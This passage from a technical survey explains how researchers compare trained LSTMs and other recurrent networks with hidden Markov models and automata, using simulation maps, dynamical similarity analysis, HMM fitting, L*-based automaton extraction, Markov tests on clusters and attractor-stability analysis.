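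Neither mutual information nor the similarity scores test how one vector leads to the next. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, did so with the idea of *simulation* from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ maps every state of N to a state of M and meets two conditions:

- Reading an input and then applying φ gives the same state as applying φ and then reading the input.
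- M gives the same output from state φ(s) as N gives from state s.

If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

The team applied this to LSTM agents on ten prediction tasks and four *bandit* tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had its own hidden parameters, such as a coin's bias. The optimal predictor for a coin only has to count heads and tails. The bias stays fixed during an episode, unlike an HMM's latent state, so these tasks test whether an LSTM accumulates evidence, not whether it tracks a changing state.

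For each LSTM, the team joined h and c into a vector of 64 numbers for prediction or 512 for bandits. They reduced this vector to its two to four directions of greatest variance, matching the number of dimensions in the optimal agent's state. They then used 500 episodes to train the map φ, a neural network with three hidden layers, and tested it on 500 others. *State dissimilarity* is the mean squared error of the mapped states. *Output dissimilarity* measures how much the predictions or rewards change when the other machine continues from the mapped state.

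After training, the optimal agent simulated the LSTMs well, with low dissimilarity in both states and outputs. The reverse was less successful. When Mikulik and colleagues put mapped optimal states into the LSTMs, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. The researchers think the LSTMs store more information than the task requires. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent the same counts, but an LSTM may have a different vector for each, and a function can map the agent's one state to only one of those vectors. This fits the theorem that a perfect predictor may subdivide the causal states.

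The method may also contribute to the failure. The map supplied only two to four directions of the LSTM's vector, and the team set the others to their averages. In trained agents, those other directions held 3% to 12% of the variance, and the LSTM may depend on some of it.

The untrained agents serve as a control, and on the bandit tasks their state dissimilarity was often about as low as that of the trained agents. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network follows a different path through its states for each history, so a flexible map can recover the counts from those states. Low state dissimilarity is therefore convincing only alongside low output dissimilarity. The few main directions also accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance before training, so low-dimensional state vectors aren't a sign of learning either.

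*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applies the same test to agents with a module that predicts future observations. On a bandit task, these agents' states were closer to the optimal states than were those of agents without the module.

### Comparing how the vectors move

*Dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) compares the movement of two systems without a trained map between their states. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced it in three steps:

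1. Join each hidden vector to several earlier ones, and reduce the result to its main directions. This gives a longer record v_t of the recent past.
2. Fit one matrix A to each system so that v_{t+1} ≈ A v_t. A nonlinear system can behave almost linearly when described with enough coordinates.
3. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two matrices most alike:

```
d(A_x, A_y) = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖
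```

C appears twice because A takes in a vector and returns another, so both have to be translated into the other system's coordinates.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks with 50 units each, including LSTMs and GRUs. The networks received occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep outputting the latest pulse on each. The task has eight memory states, and every network solved it with eight stable points arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance nevertheless separated the networks by architecture. DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them identified the architecture only slightly better than chance. A poor Procrustes score between an LSTM and a reference model may therefore reflect the LSTM's architecture more than its computation.

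The opposite error, treating different systems as the same, is also possible. Ostrow and colleagues took three noisy systems, one with two stable points, one with a line of stable points and one with a single stable point, and adjusted the inputs so that their average paths were the same. Procrustes distance did not distinguish the systems, but a classifier based on DSA identified them correctly almost every time.

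DSA fits a matrix A but no separate term for the input, which is a serious limitation for comparing LSTMs that read HMM data. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) showed in *InputDSA* that this can make similar systems look different if they receive different inputs. Their version fits v_{t+1} ≈ A v_t + B u_t, where u_t is the input, and compares A and B separately. They tested it on random 20-unit networks, observing only two units in each, and scored how well the distances grouped networks with the same internal dynamics, with 1 being perfect. In one example, DSA scored 0.60, a standard method of fitting A and B scored 0.68, and their improved method scored 0.94.

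Even this model suits an HMM imperfectly, because it adds the effect of a symbol to the effect of the current state. In the machine that tracks whether a count is even or odd, a 1 flips the state and a 0 preserves it. A sum of a state term and a symbol term cannot express that rule unless the researcher adds coordinates that combine the two. The belief update has the same problem, because each symbol multiplies the belief by a different matrix.

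Other work raises doubts about what the distances mean. According to *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024), DSA works only if the researcher chooses a suitable number of earlier vectors to include. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* applies DSA and SVCCA to the same networks. It finds that four factors affect how much the dynamics vary between networks but don't constrain the variation in their representations in the same way, so a high score on one measure can't replace a high score on the other.

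Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, make a more basic objection. They define two systems as performing the same computation if a one-to-one relabelling of states turns one system's update into the other's. DSA instead searches over rotations and reflections of the fitted coordinates. These need not correspond to relabellings of states, or valid relabellings to them, so the distance doesn't prove that two systems are equivalent when it is small or that they differ when it is large.

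Godara and colleagues' alternative, *conjugacy-based similarity analysis*, considers only matrices that come from an actual relabelling. In tests on a simple system whose state is a single number, it correctly matched relabelled copies that DSA classified as different systems. But the candidate relabellings they supplied always included the right one, and supplying such a set would be hard for an LSTM with hundreds of numbers in its vectors.

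A one-to-one relabelling is also too strict a requirement for comparing an LSTM with a belief update, because an LSTM can predict perfectly while using several vectors for the same belief. The appropriate test is whether the belief update can simulate the LSTM, because a function can map many vectors to one belief. This is the direction that succeeded for Mikulik and colleagues.

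## Fitting an HMM or an automaton to a trained LSTM

Alignment and similarity scores require a reference model with known states. Natural text doesn't come with such a model, so researchers sometimes fit a model with discrete states to the trained LSTM. An HMM fitted to the hidden vectors describes where they lie and how they change from one time step to the next, while an automaton extracted from the network describes how it responds to input strings.

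### Treating hidden vectors as the output of an HMM

To fit an HMM to an LSTM, the researcher treats the hidden vector at each step as the HMM's emission. Each latent state i has a Gaussian distribution over vectors, with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i:

```
p(h_t | s_t = i) = N(h_t; μ_i, Σ_i)
```

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted this model to the vectors of a two-layer LSTM in five steps:

1. Cluster the vectors with k-means and use the clusters as a first guess at the states.
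2. Draw a sequence of states using the current parameters. A forward pass computes the probability of each state from the vectors so far. A backward pass then draws the last state, and each earlier state in the light of the one after it.
3. Count the transitions in the drawn sequence, and draw a new transition table from the range of tables that those counts make plausible.
4. Draw a new mean and covariance for each state, based on the vectors now assigned to it.
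5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Unlike k-means, this procedure uses the order of the vectors, so it assigns a vector halfway between two groups to the state that better fits the steps before and after it.

Like k-means, fitting an HMM produces the requested number of states whether or not the vectors form groups. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez chose 20 states because the 20 directions of greatest variance accounted for almost all the variance in the vectors. But the number of directions is a poor guide to the number of states, since vectors can form any number of clusters along a single line or fill 20 dimensions without forming any.

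The fitted covariance also includes variation that looks like random noise but is determined by earlier inputs. In the untrained network with the rule h' = 0.3h + 0.7x, for example, h lies in one of two narrow ranges after a 1, depending on the symbol before it. A two-state Gaussian HMM would probably cover both ranges with one state and treat the difference between them as chance. But the range that h falls in identifies the previous symbol exactly, and 30% of the difference carries over to the next step. The HMM assumes that such deviations are independent from step to step, given the states.

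The fitted transition probabilities reflect both the unpredictability of the next symbol and differences between vectors in the same state that affect where the network goes next. Because the model is fitted without the symbols, its transition table can't separate these two sources of uncertainty.

### How well the fitted HMM predicts text

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used three collections of text: one million characters of Shakespeare, five million of the Linux source code and five million of the Penn Treebank, a standard language corpus. They scored each model by the average log-likelihood of the next character on held-out text, where closer to zero is better. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez reported these scores in the first version of the paper:

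| Model | Shakespeare | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 20-state HMM fitted to LSTM vectors | −2.74 | −2.58 |
| 10-state HMM trained on the text | −2.69 | −2.43 |
| 20-state HMM trained on the text | −2.50 | −2.28 |
| LSTM with 5 units | −2.41 | −2.22 |
| Hybrid: 5 LSTM units, 20 HMM states | −2.26 | −2.06 |
| LSTM with 10 units | −2.23 | −1.99 |
| LSTM with 20 units | −2.03 | −1.72 |
| Hybrid: 20 LSTM units, 20 HMM states | −2.02 | −1.71 |

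On Shakespeare, the HMM fitted to LSTM vectors was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among 15 characters. The figure was 12 for the 20-state HMM trained on the text and 11 for the 5-unit LSTM. The fitted HMM even did worse than an HMM trained on the text that had half as many states.

This is evidence that 20 Gaussian states can't replace the LSTM, but it doesn't show that the LSTM has no HMM-like states. The fitting procedure favours states that describe where the vectors lie, and the directions in which the vectors vary most may not be the ones that matter for predicting the next character. The table also has no score for the two-layer LSTM that supplied the vectors, so the HMM's score can't be compared with that LSTM's. The paper doesn't explain how a state that emits vectors assigns probabilities to characters.

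### Hybrids and "complementary" features

The hybrids combine the two models instead of using one to explain the other. In the *sequential hybrid*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez first trained an HMM on the text, then trained a one-layer LSTM whose output layer received both the HMM's current state probabilities and the LSTM's own vector. In the *joint hybrid*, they trained both parts together by gradient descent.

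Adding 20 HMM states to a 5-unit LSTM improved its score on Shakespeare by 0.15, but adding them to a 20-unit LSTM improved the score by only 0.01. The 5-unit hybrid had 2,165 parameters and scored slightly worse than a plain 10-unit LSTM with 2,130, so adding the HMM was no more parameter-efficient than adding LSTM units.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez first reported a score of −3.02 on Shakespeare for the joint hybrid with 10 units and 10 states, the worst result for that text. In the later version of their paper, its score was −2.12, better than the sequential hybrid's −2.19. On the Linux code, the sequential hybrid did better, with −2.14 against the joint hybrid's −2.19.

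The colour-coded comparison of ten HMM states with ten LSTM clusters shows what each part of a hybrid learned. On Shakespeare, the HMM had one state for punctuation and the ends of words and another for some vowels. The LSTM's punctuation cluster left out commas, and no LSTM cluster matched the vowels. On the Linux code, the HMM put brackets and punctuation in one state, while the LSTM separated opening from closing brackets. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez describe the features learned by the two parts as complementary.

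Complementary features are evidence that the LSTM and the HMM encode different information. If an LSTM's vector already contained the HMM's state probabilities in linear form, giving them to the output layer again couldn't improve the best possible prediction. The gain for the 5-unit LSTM shows that its vector lacked some of this information, as expected, since five numbers can't linearly encode 20 independent probabilities. The gain disappeared at 20 units, which could mean that the larger LSTM had learned the same information as the HMM, or that it had learned other features that predict better.

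The colouring can't settle this because the clusters came from the LSTM inside the hybrid. The output layer already had the HMM's probabilities, so learning the same features in the LSTM would have done little to reduce the training error. An LSTM trained alone might have had clusters much closer to the HMM's states.

*Hidden Markov models as recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a recurrent network for modelling disease that has the same parameters and likelihood function as an HMM when trained on the same data. The network was designed to match the HMM, so the match is not evidence about what an ordinary LSTM learns.

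### Extracting an automaton by questioning the network

An automaton treats the symbols as inputs, so it doesn't model their effect as random movement. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts deterministic finite automata from networks that accept or reject strings. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, with the trained network as the teacher.

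L* defines a state by what happens next. Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings that contain three consecutive 0s. L* asks it to classify various strings and arranges the answers in a table, with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation:

| Read so far | Then nothing | Then 0 | Then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | reject | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject | accept |
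| 00 | reject | accept | accept |
| 000 | accept | accept | accept |

L* treats two beginnings with the same row as the same state. The four rows here are all different, so the DFA has four states. To find the transitions, L* adds a symbol to each beginning and looks for the matching row. For example, adding a 1 to 00 gives the same row as the empty string, so that transition leads back to the start state.

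L* starts with only the first column. The network rejects the empty string, 0 and 1, so L* proposes a one-state DFA that rejects everything. It then needs a counterexample, a string that the network and the DFA classify differently, such as 000. L* uses each counterexample to add rows or columns and propose a new DFA.

Finding counterexamples is the hard part, because nobody can list all the vectors an LSTM might reach. Weiss and colleagues run the network and the proposed DFA side by side while dividing the network's vectors into regions. For an LSTM, each vector joins h and c from every layer. The procedure is:

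1. Start with the whole space as one region.
2. Feed the network and the DFA the same strings, shortest first, and record which DFA state goes with each region.
3. If the two classify a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same region but different DFA states, find a continuation after which the DFA accepts one string and rejects the other. Run the network on both extended strings.
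5. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region contains vectors with different futures, so split it and start again from step 2.
6. Accept the DFA when no conflicts remain.

The procedure addresses Kolen's objection that nearby vectors can have different futures, because it splits a region when it finds such a pair. Every state in the final DFA also reflects a difference that L* observed in the network's answers, whereas clustering can create redundant states. However, accepting the DFA doesn't prove that it is equivalent to the network, because the regions may be too coarse to reveal a remaining disagreement.

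### Results for LSTMs

The most complete results for LSTMs are in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*. Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs and trained two-layer LSTMs of three sizes on each. They gave L* 30 seconds per network and kept its last proposal if time ran out. They also built DFAs from k-means clusters, trying seven values of k from 1 to 31 and keeping the best.

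The table covers the languages with three symbols. Each row is an average over ten LSTMs, and accuracy means agreement with the LSTM on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

| States in target DFA | LSTM size | States found by L* | Accuracy, L* | Accuracy, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10.8 | 100% | 85% |
| 5 | 100 | 5.0 | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 500 | 5.0 | 100% | 85% |
| 10 | 50 | 67.8 | 88% | 67% |
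| 10 | 100 | 23.4 | 99% | 74% |
| 10 | 500 | 10.0 | 100% | 89% |

The automata extracted from the largest LSTMs were the smallest, because those networks had learned the languages best. A DFA needs extra states to reproduce a network's mistakes, and the 50-unit LSTMs averaged only 91% accuracy on the ten-state languages.

K-means did much better on GRUs, with 99% to 100% accuracy on the five-state languages. Weiss and colleagues do not establish why. In LSTMs, large entries of c may dominate the distances that k-means uses, and the limit of 31 clusters may be too low if each state occupies many regions. An inaccurate automaton from k-means is weak evidence that an LSTM lacks discrete states, since L* often extracted an accurate automaton from the same network.

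Extraction can also reveal errors that an ordinary test misses. In their original paper, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within two seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* produced a 134-state DFA whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The LSTM had evidently learned something more complicated than the intended automaton.

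Another LSTM learned to recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited nesting. After each counterexample, L* produced a DFA that handled one more level of nesting, reaching eight levels before time ran out. A series of larger and larger automata can therefore mean that a network is counting. Extraction from an LSTM trained on the Simple Nonunifilar Source might produce a similar series, since predicting that process also requires counting.

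### Merging states that look alike

L* can choose which strings to ask about. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start instead from a fixed sample. They build a *prefix tree*, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of every sampled string. Each state carries the network's accept-or-reject decision and its hidden vector at that point. They then merge two states if

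- the network gives both the same decision, and
- the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 1 − κ, where κ is usually 0.01.

A merged state keeps the transitions of both original states, which creates loops and lets the automaton handle strings outside the sample. A final step reduces the automaton to the smallest one that accepts the same strings.

The experiments used simple recurrent networks with 100 units on the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven small regular languages. With 300 sampled strings, the method found the correct DFA for six of the languages in every run and for the remaining one in three of five runs.

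These tests did not use an LSTM. Merrill and Tsilivis warn that a DFA extracted from an LSTM may only approximate more complex behaviour, because LSTMs can count. Their similarity rule might make the approximation worse, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. If an LSTM stored a count as the length of its cell vector, the rule could merge states with different counts.

### Automata with probabilities

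An automaton fitted to an LSTM that predicts the next symbol must also predict the next symbol. A *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton* (PDFA) does this. It has fixed transitions, like a DFA, and each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol. Apart from its end-of-string symbol, a PDFA is the same kind of model as a unifilar HMM.

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to extract probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs). The table holds probabilities instead of accept-or-reject answers. Since an LSTM may never give exactly the same probabilities after two different prefixes, two rows count as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

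They tested two-layer LSTMs on three languages in which the state can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. The PDFAs that generate these languages had nine, five and four states. The method recovered all three structures exactly, and the extracted PDFAs always agreed with the LSTMs on the most likely next symbol. N-gram models, which use only the last few symbols, disagreed with the LSTMs 12% to 19% of the time. For unifilar processes of this size, an LSTM can therefore behave almost exactly like the process that generated its data.

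The results were more mixed for ten LSTMs trained on languages from a prediction competition, some of them generated by HMMs. On three small synthetic languages, the PDFAs had 152, 962 and 675 states and chose a different most likely symbol from the LSTM 9%, 8% and 33% of the time. N-grams disagreed with the LSTM more often on these languages, 28% to 46% of the time. On six others, n-grams disagreed less often than the PDFAs, 8% to 44% of the time compared with 30% to 65%.

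The tolerance partly determines the number of states. For the language that gave 152 states at t = 0.05, the algorithm accepted a single state at t = 0.1. The A and B process shows why. A perfect predictor's probability that the next symbol is a 1 can come arbitrarily close to any value between about 0.28 and 0.72. Each PDFA state has one fixed probability, so it can match the predictor to within t only over a range at most 2t wide. The PDFA therefore needs at least 3 states at t = 0.1, 5 at t = 0.05 and 23 at t = 0.01. For the Zero-One-Random process, a perfect predictor needs only seven states, one for each belief, however small the tolerance. Repeating the extraction at several tolerances can help distinguish a finite set of states from a continuous range of beliefs.

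*Weighted automata* avoid this growth by using a matrix for each symbol, like the matrices T^(x), but whose entries need not be probabilities. *Spectral learning* builds a weighted automaton from a table of the probabilities that the network gives to many combinations of beginning and continuation, with one row per beginning. For a perfect predictor of the A and B process, every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, one for each latent state. A weighted automaton with two states can therefore reproduce the predictions exactly, although no PDFA can.

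Those two states need not be A and B, because any invertible linear change of coordinates gives the same predictions. Real LSTMs are also imperfect, and on the three small synthetic languages, the best weighted automata had 5 to 12 states but their most likely symbol differed from the LSTMs' 26% to 47% of the time.

### Same outputs, different structure

The PDFA algorithm uses only the probabilities a model outputs, not its hidden vectors, so it would return the same automaton for an LSTM, a transformer or a lookup table that gave the same probabilities. An exact match therefore shows that an LSTM behaves like a unifilar HMM, but not that its hidden vectors form one group per state.

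Merrill and Tsilivis trained a simple recurrent network that classified every development string correctly after both 2 and 20 epochs, but they could extract a correct DFA from far fewer strings after 20 epochs. In six of the seven languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued. Training seems to have moved hidden vectors with the same role closer together after the outputs had stopped improving.

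The networks that Torre and colleagues trained are another example, since they matched the HMMs' outputs without having separate resting points for the latent states. Equal prediction scores are even weaker evidence of similar states. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez found that a 10-state HMM, an LSTM and a hybrid all scored −0.54 on heartbeat data from several patients, but the models could have reached that score with similar or different states.

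A researcher can test internal structure by labeling each hidden vector with its state in the extracted automaton, then checking whether vectors with the same label lie together. The search for counterexamples gives a partial answer, because it divides the hidden space into regions that also define an automaton. Weiss and colleagues found that this automaton was often less accurate than the one L* had built from the network's outputs. But the search made the regions only as fine as it required, so finer regions might have produced a more accurate one.

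### Testing whether the clusters are Markov

Fitting an HMM to hidden vectors relies on the Markov assumption without testing it. The test is to label every step with its cluster and measure how much the previous cluster a tells us about the next cluster c when we already know the current one, b:

```
I = Σ p(a, b, c) · log₂ [ p(c | a, b) / p(c | b) ]
```

I is zero if the previous cluster makes no difference. Even then, an estimate from a finite sample is slightly above zero by chance, so the researcher should also compute it after shuffling the previous clusters among steps with the same current cluster. With 20 clusters there are 8,000 combinations of a, b and c, so the test can need a lot of data.

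Suppose a network reads the A and B process and its hidden states form two clusters, one for each value of the latest symbol. When the current cluster is "1", the next is also "1" with probability 0.70 if the previous cluster was "1", but 0.54 if it was "0". The mutual information I between the previous and next clusters, given the current one, is about 0.018 bits. A Markov sequence of 1,000 steps would give an estimate of about 0.001 bits by chance. The sequence of clusters therefore isn't Markov, so the clusters can't be the latent states.

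The result changes if the test also takes account of the next symbol. The next cluster is then certain, and the previous one adds nothing. The two clusters are perfectly good states of a machine that remembers one symbol, but that machine is not the HMM. A researcher should therefore run the test both with and without the symbol:

| Clusters | Does the previous cluster matter? | Does it matter once the next symbol is known? |
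|---|---|---|
| Latest symbol, A and B process | yes | no |
| More likely state, A and B process | yes | yes |
| Latent state, Zero-One-Random, from the third symbol | no | no |

The second row describes a network that stores the exact belief, which the researcher has split into two clusters at 0.5. The belief in A is 0.92 after 11 and 0.58 after 01, so both vectors are in the A cluster, but the cluster one symbol earlier was A for 11 and B for 01. If the next symbol is a 0, the belief after 11 falls to 0.56 and stays in the A cluster, while the belief after 01 falls to 0.25 and moves to B. The network predicts perfectly, but its two clusters fail both tests because they discard part of the belief.

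Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, use a stricter form of this idea to build an automaton. Their algorithm starts with one state and splits any state that leaves the output or the next state ambiguous for some input. It also merges states that can't be distinguished by their outputs, and it stops when no ambiguity remains. A recurrent network's current vector and input determine its next vector, so any ambiguity must come from differences between vectors in the same cluster. If those differences depend on symbols further back, the previous cluster alone may not reveal them.

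They applied it to an echo state network (a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are not trained) that had learned to predict words in artificial sentences. The first few automata were readable and showed, for example, that the network nearly always predicted "that" after a noun. Removing all the ambiguity took 38 rounds and produced an automaton too large to read easily.

Passing the Markov test helps identify latent states only when the clusters are few and predict the next symbol about as well as the network does. A single cluster containing every vector always passes the test, and so do clusters that each contain one vector that never recurs.

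## Testing whether clusters work as states

Clustering, probing and model fitting mostly describe the vectors that a network produces when nobody interferes with it. Changing a vector and then letting the network read more symbols is a more direct test of whether a cluster does the job of a state. A cluster works as a state if:

- small disturbances to its vectors fade, or at least never change a later prediction;
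- all its vectors lead to the same predictions when the network reads the same symbols next;
- moving the network to another cluster changes its predictions as the reference model requires.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online book on neural networks and automata, gives a formal version for automata ("DTRNN" stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network). Each state q has its own region X_q in the space of hidden vectors, and no two regions overlap. Whenever the automaton moves from q to r on symbol x, the network's update f_x has to send every point of X_q into X_r:

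```
f_x(X_q) ⊆ X_r
```

The definition also requires every point in a region to give the output that the automaton gives in that state. Test strings reach only some of these points, so perturbing the vectors is a way to test the others.

A disturbance can last without causing errors in identifying the state. The rule h' = x(1 − h) tracks the Even Process with a single number. If something shifts h from 0 to 0.1, a run of 1s makes h alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 until the next 0 resets it. A threshold at 0.5 still gives the correct state throughout. But new disturbances of 0.1 at every step could add up and reach the threshold after five steps.

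Even a perfect predictor of the A and B process fails this standard if a researcher splits its vectors into two clusters, because each cluster mixes vectors that lead to different predictions. For such a process, researchers have to compare the vectors with belief states and test whether a changed vector leads to the right predictions for the changed belief.

### Fixed points, attractors and linearization

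A *fixed point* is a vector that the network's update leaves unchanged. It is an *attractor* if the network returns to it after any small enough disturbance, and its *basin* is the set of vectors from which the network converges to it. A network with two attractors can store one bit, because it stays in whichever basin it starts in.

A one-unit network with the update h' = tanh(2h) can store a bit as a value of h near 0.96 or −0.96. Both values are stable fixed points, and a third fixed point at 0 is the boundary between their basins of attraction. If a disturbance moves h from 0.96 to 0.5, the next values are 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, so the network recovers. If the disturbance moves h to −0.1, the network drifts to −0.96 and the stored bit is wrong.

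*Linearization* replaces the update near a fixed point with its best linear approximation. When the state is a single number, the slope of the update at that point determines how small disturbances change. The slope at 0.96 is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The slope at 0 is 2, so a small disturbance doubles.

For longer vectors the slope becomes a matrix, the *Jacobian*, which holds the rate at which each entry of the new vector changes with each entry of the old one. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink along particular directions. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, the fixed point is an attractor. For an LSTM layer with 64 units, the Jacobian covers both h and c, so it has 128 rows and 128 columns. A cell whose forget gate stays near 1 tends to add an eigenvalue near 1, and disturbances to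 that cell last a long time.

A network that reads symbols has a different update for each symbol. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tino, Horne and colleagues (1995) studied how such a network behaves when it reads the same symbol repeatedly. They trained a network with two recurrent units to imitate a machine with three states, A, B and C. The symbol a leaves the machine's state unchanged if it is in A or C. Under repeated a's, the network had one attractor inside the region for A and another inside the region for C. The symbol b switches the machine back and forth between A and B, and under repeated b's the network settled into a matching orbit of two points. A larger network reproduced a cycle of five states as an orbit of five points.

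Disturbances can fade even when a cluster doesn't work as a state. They fade in the untrained network with the rule h' = 0.3h + 0.7x, but repeated 1s move h towards 1 from any starting point and repeated 0s move it towards 0, so the network can't retain anything older than its recent input.

In the A and B process, an observer's beliefs also converge when a symbol repeats, whatever the observer believed before. A perfect predictor of this process therefore needs only one attractor for each symbol, not a separate one for each latent state under the same input.

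### What a robust automaton requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network which robustly performs a DFA's computation must organise its space of vectors to mimic the smallest DFA that performs the same computation. "Robustly" means that the vectors for "accept" and "reject" form two separate closed regions, which include their own edges, and that the vector finishes in the correct region for every string, even if noise moves it by any amount up to some fixed ε > 0 at every step.

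Under these conditions, each state of the smallest DFA has its own closed set of vectors. The sets don't overlap, and each contains at least a small ball. If a symbol keeps the DFA in its current state, the network has an attractor for that symbol.

The noise condition makes the result plausible without the full proof. Suppose a string takes the network to a vector v when there is no noise. Noise at the last step could move the vector anywhere within ε of v, and the network must still classify every continuation correctly. All vectors in that ball therefore lead to the same classification of each continuation. Any two states of the smallest DFA classify some continuation differently, so the balls around vectors for different states can't overlap.

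Without noise, a network can imitate a DFA exactly and still not meet the standard. Tino and colleagues point out that vectors that don't belong to a state might then lie arbitrarily close to vectors that do, so even a tiny disturbance could cause an error.

Casey also concluded that networks with such noise can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof was technically incorrect because it relied on more than the theorem had stated. In *Correction to Proof*, Casey (1998) restated the theorem in a more general form and proved it.

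Noise limits the number of states a network can have. The vectors of a network with two tanh units lie in a square with sides of length 2. If ε is 0.1, each state needs its own disc of radius 0.1, and at most about 150 such discs fit without overlapping. This calculation doesn't apply directly to an LSTM, because entries of c can grow without a fixed limit. But a cell that counts with its forget gate at 1 never corrects an error. If noise adds 0.01 at every step, the count is off by 0.5 after 50 steps.

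Whether the noise has an upper limit also affects which languages a network can recognise. Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with Gaussian noise can't recognise many regular languages. Gaussian noise is usually small but has no upper limit, so on a long enough string it will push the vector out of any region.

Casey's theorem covers networks that accept or reject strings. Similar reasoning applies to an LSTM that predicts a process with finitely many beliefs, if any two different beliefs eventually lead to clearly different predictions. On the A and B process, noise that slightly changes the stored belief only slightly changes the predictions, so the vectors don't have to fall into separate regions.

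### Networks that only fit their training strings

The theorem assumes that the network answers correctly on every string, but a network can fit its training strings and still get others wrong. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained networks on the seven Tomita languages, using only the few example strings from Tomita's original work. Each network had two recurrent units and 17 adjustable parameters.

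One analysis groups hidden-state vectors by the answers the network would give from that point on, not by the distance between them. It begins with two groups, the vectors at which the network accepts the input and those at which it rejects it. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same symbol, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. If the process stops, the groups are the states of an automaton that gives the same answer as the network on every input.

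A computer can only do this approximately, so Blair and Pollack laid grids of 200 by 200 and 500 by 500 points over the space of vectors and compared the number of states on each. The network probably behaves like a finite automaton if the number stays the same on the finer grid, and probably doesn't if the number grows sharply.

| Tomita language | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | States after more training | Smallest DFA |
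|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | still growing | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | still growing | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | still growing | 5 |

Five of the seven networks had learned their training strings without becoming finite automata, and three of those still had not become finite automata after 10,000 epochs. The change to a finite automaton could be abrupt. Between epochs 371 and 372, the weights of the network for language 4 changed by only 0.004, yet the largest automaton on the fine grid shrank from 2,564 states to 4.

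The vectors of the network for language 5 looked scattered, with no obvious clusters, yet the analysis found an automaton with seven states. Casey's theorem allows this because it requires separate regions, but the vectors don't have to bunch together inside them. A clustering algorithm could easily have missed these states.

### Adding noise inside the clusters

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tested stability by pushing vectors out of their clusters. They used simple recurrent networks (Elman networks) with 20 tanh units, and they also added noise during training:

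```
h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + h_{t−1} ⊙ n_t + b)
```

Here n_t is a vector of random numbers with a mean of 0 and, in most experiments, a standard deviation of 1. The tanh curve is steep near 0 and almost flat near −1 and 1, so a unit can give a steady output only by staying near one of the extremes. A penalty on large weights pushes units that the network doesn't need towards 0, where the noise has little effect because it is multiplied by the unit's previous value.

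The tasks were nine regular languages, including parity and the Tomita languages, and digit-by-digit addition of two numbers in base 2 or base 4. The networks reached 100% accuracy on every task. On Tomita's third language, only four of the 20 units were active, with values always close to −1 or 1, and the vectors formed eight compact clusters. Each symbol took all the vectors in a given cluster to the same next cluster. Treating the clusters as states and merging the equivalent ones gave the smallest DFA for the language, which has five states.

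The network for base-4 addition had 14 clusters, but only one unit sent its output back into the recurrent layer. That unit presumably held the carry, which is all the network has to remember from one digit to the next. Most of the differences between the clusters therefore concerned the current output and had no effect on later outputs.

To test stability, Oliva and Lago-Fernández placed a network in a cluster, added Gaussian noise of size 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 to its vector, and let it read five more symbols. They did this for every cluster and every string of five symbols. The average distance from the expected cluster centre fell almost to zero within a few steps, and the network went on to the same clusters as it would have without the noise.

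These clusters nearly meet the whole standard. Disturbances faded, vectors from the same cluster moved to the same next cluster, and a network placed in any cluster followed the transitions of the extracted DFA. But any two clusters differ by about 2 in at least one active unit, ten times the largest noise level, so the test doesn't show how far a vector can move before the network ends up in the wrong state.

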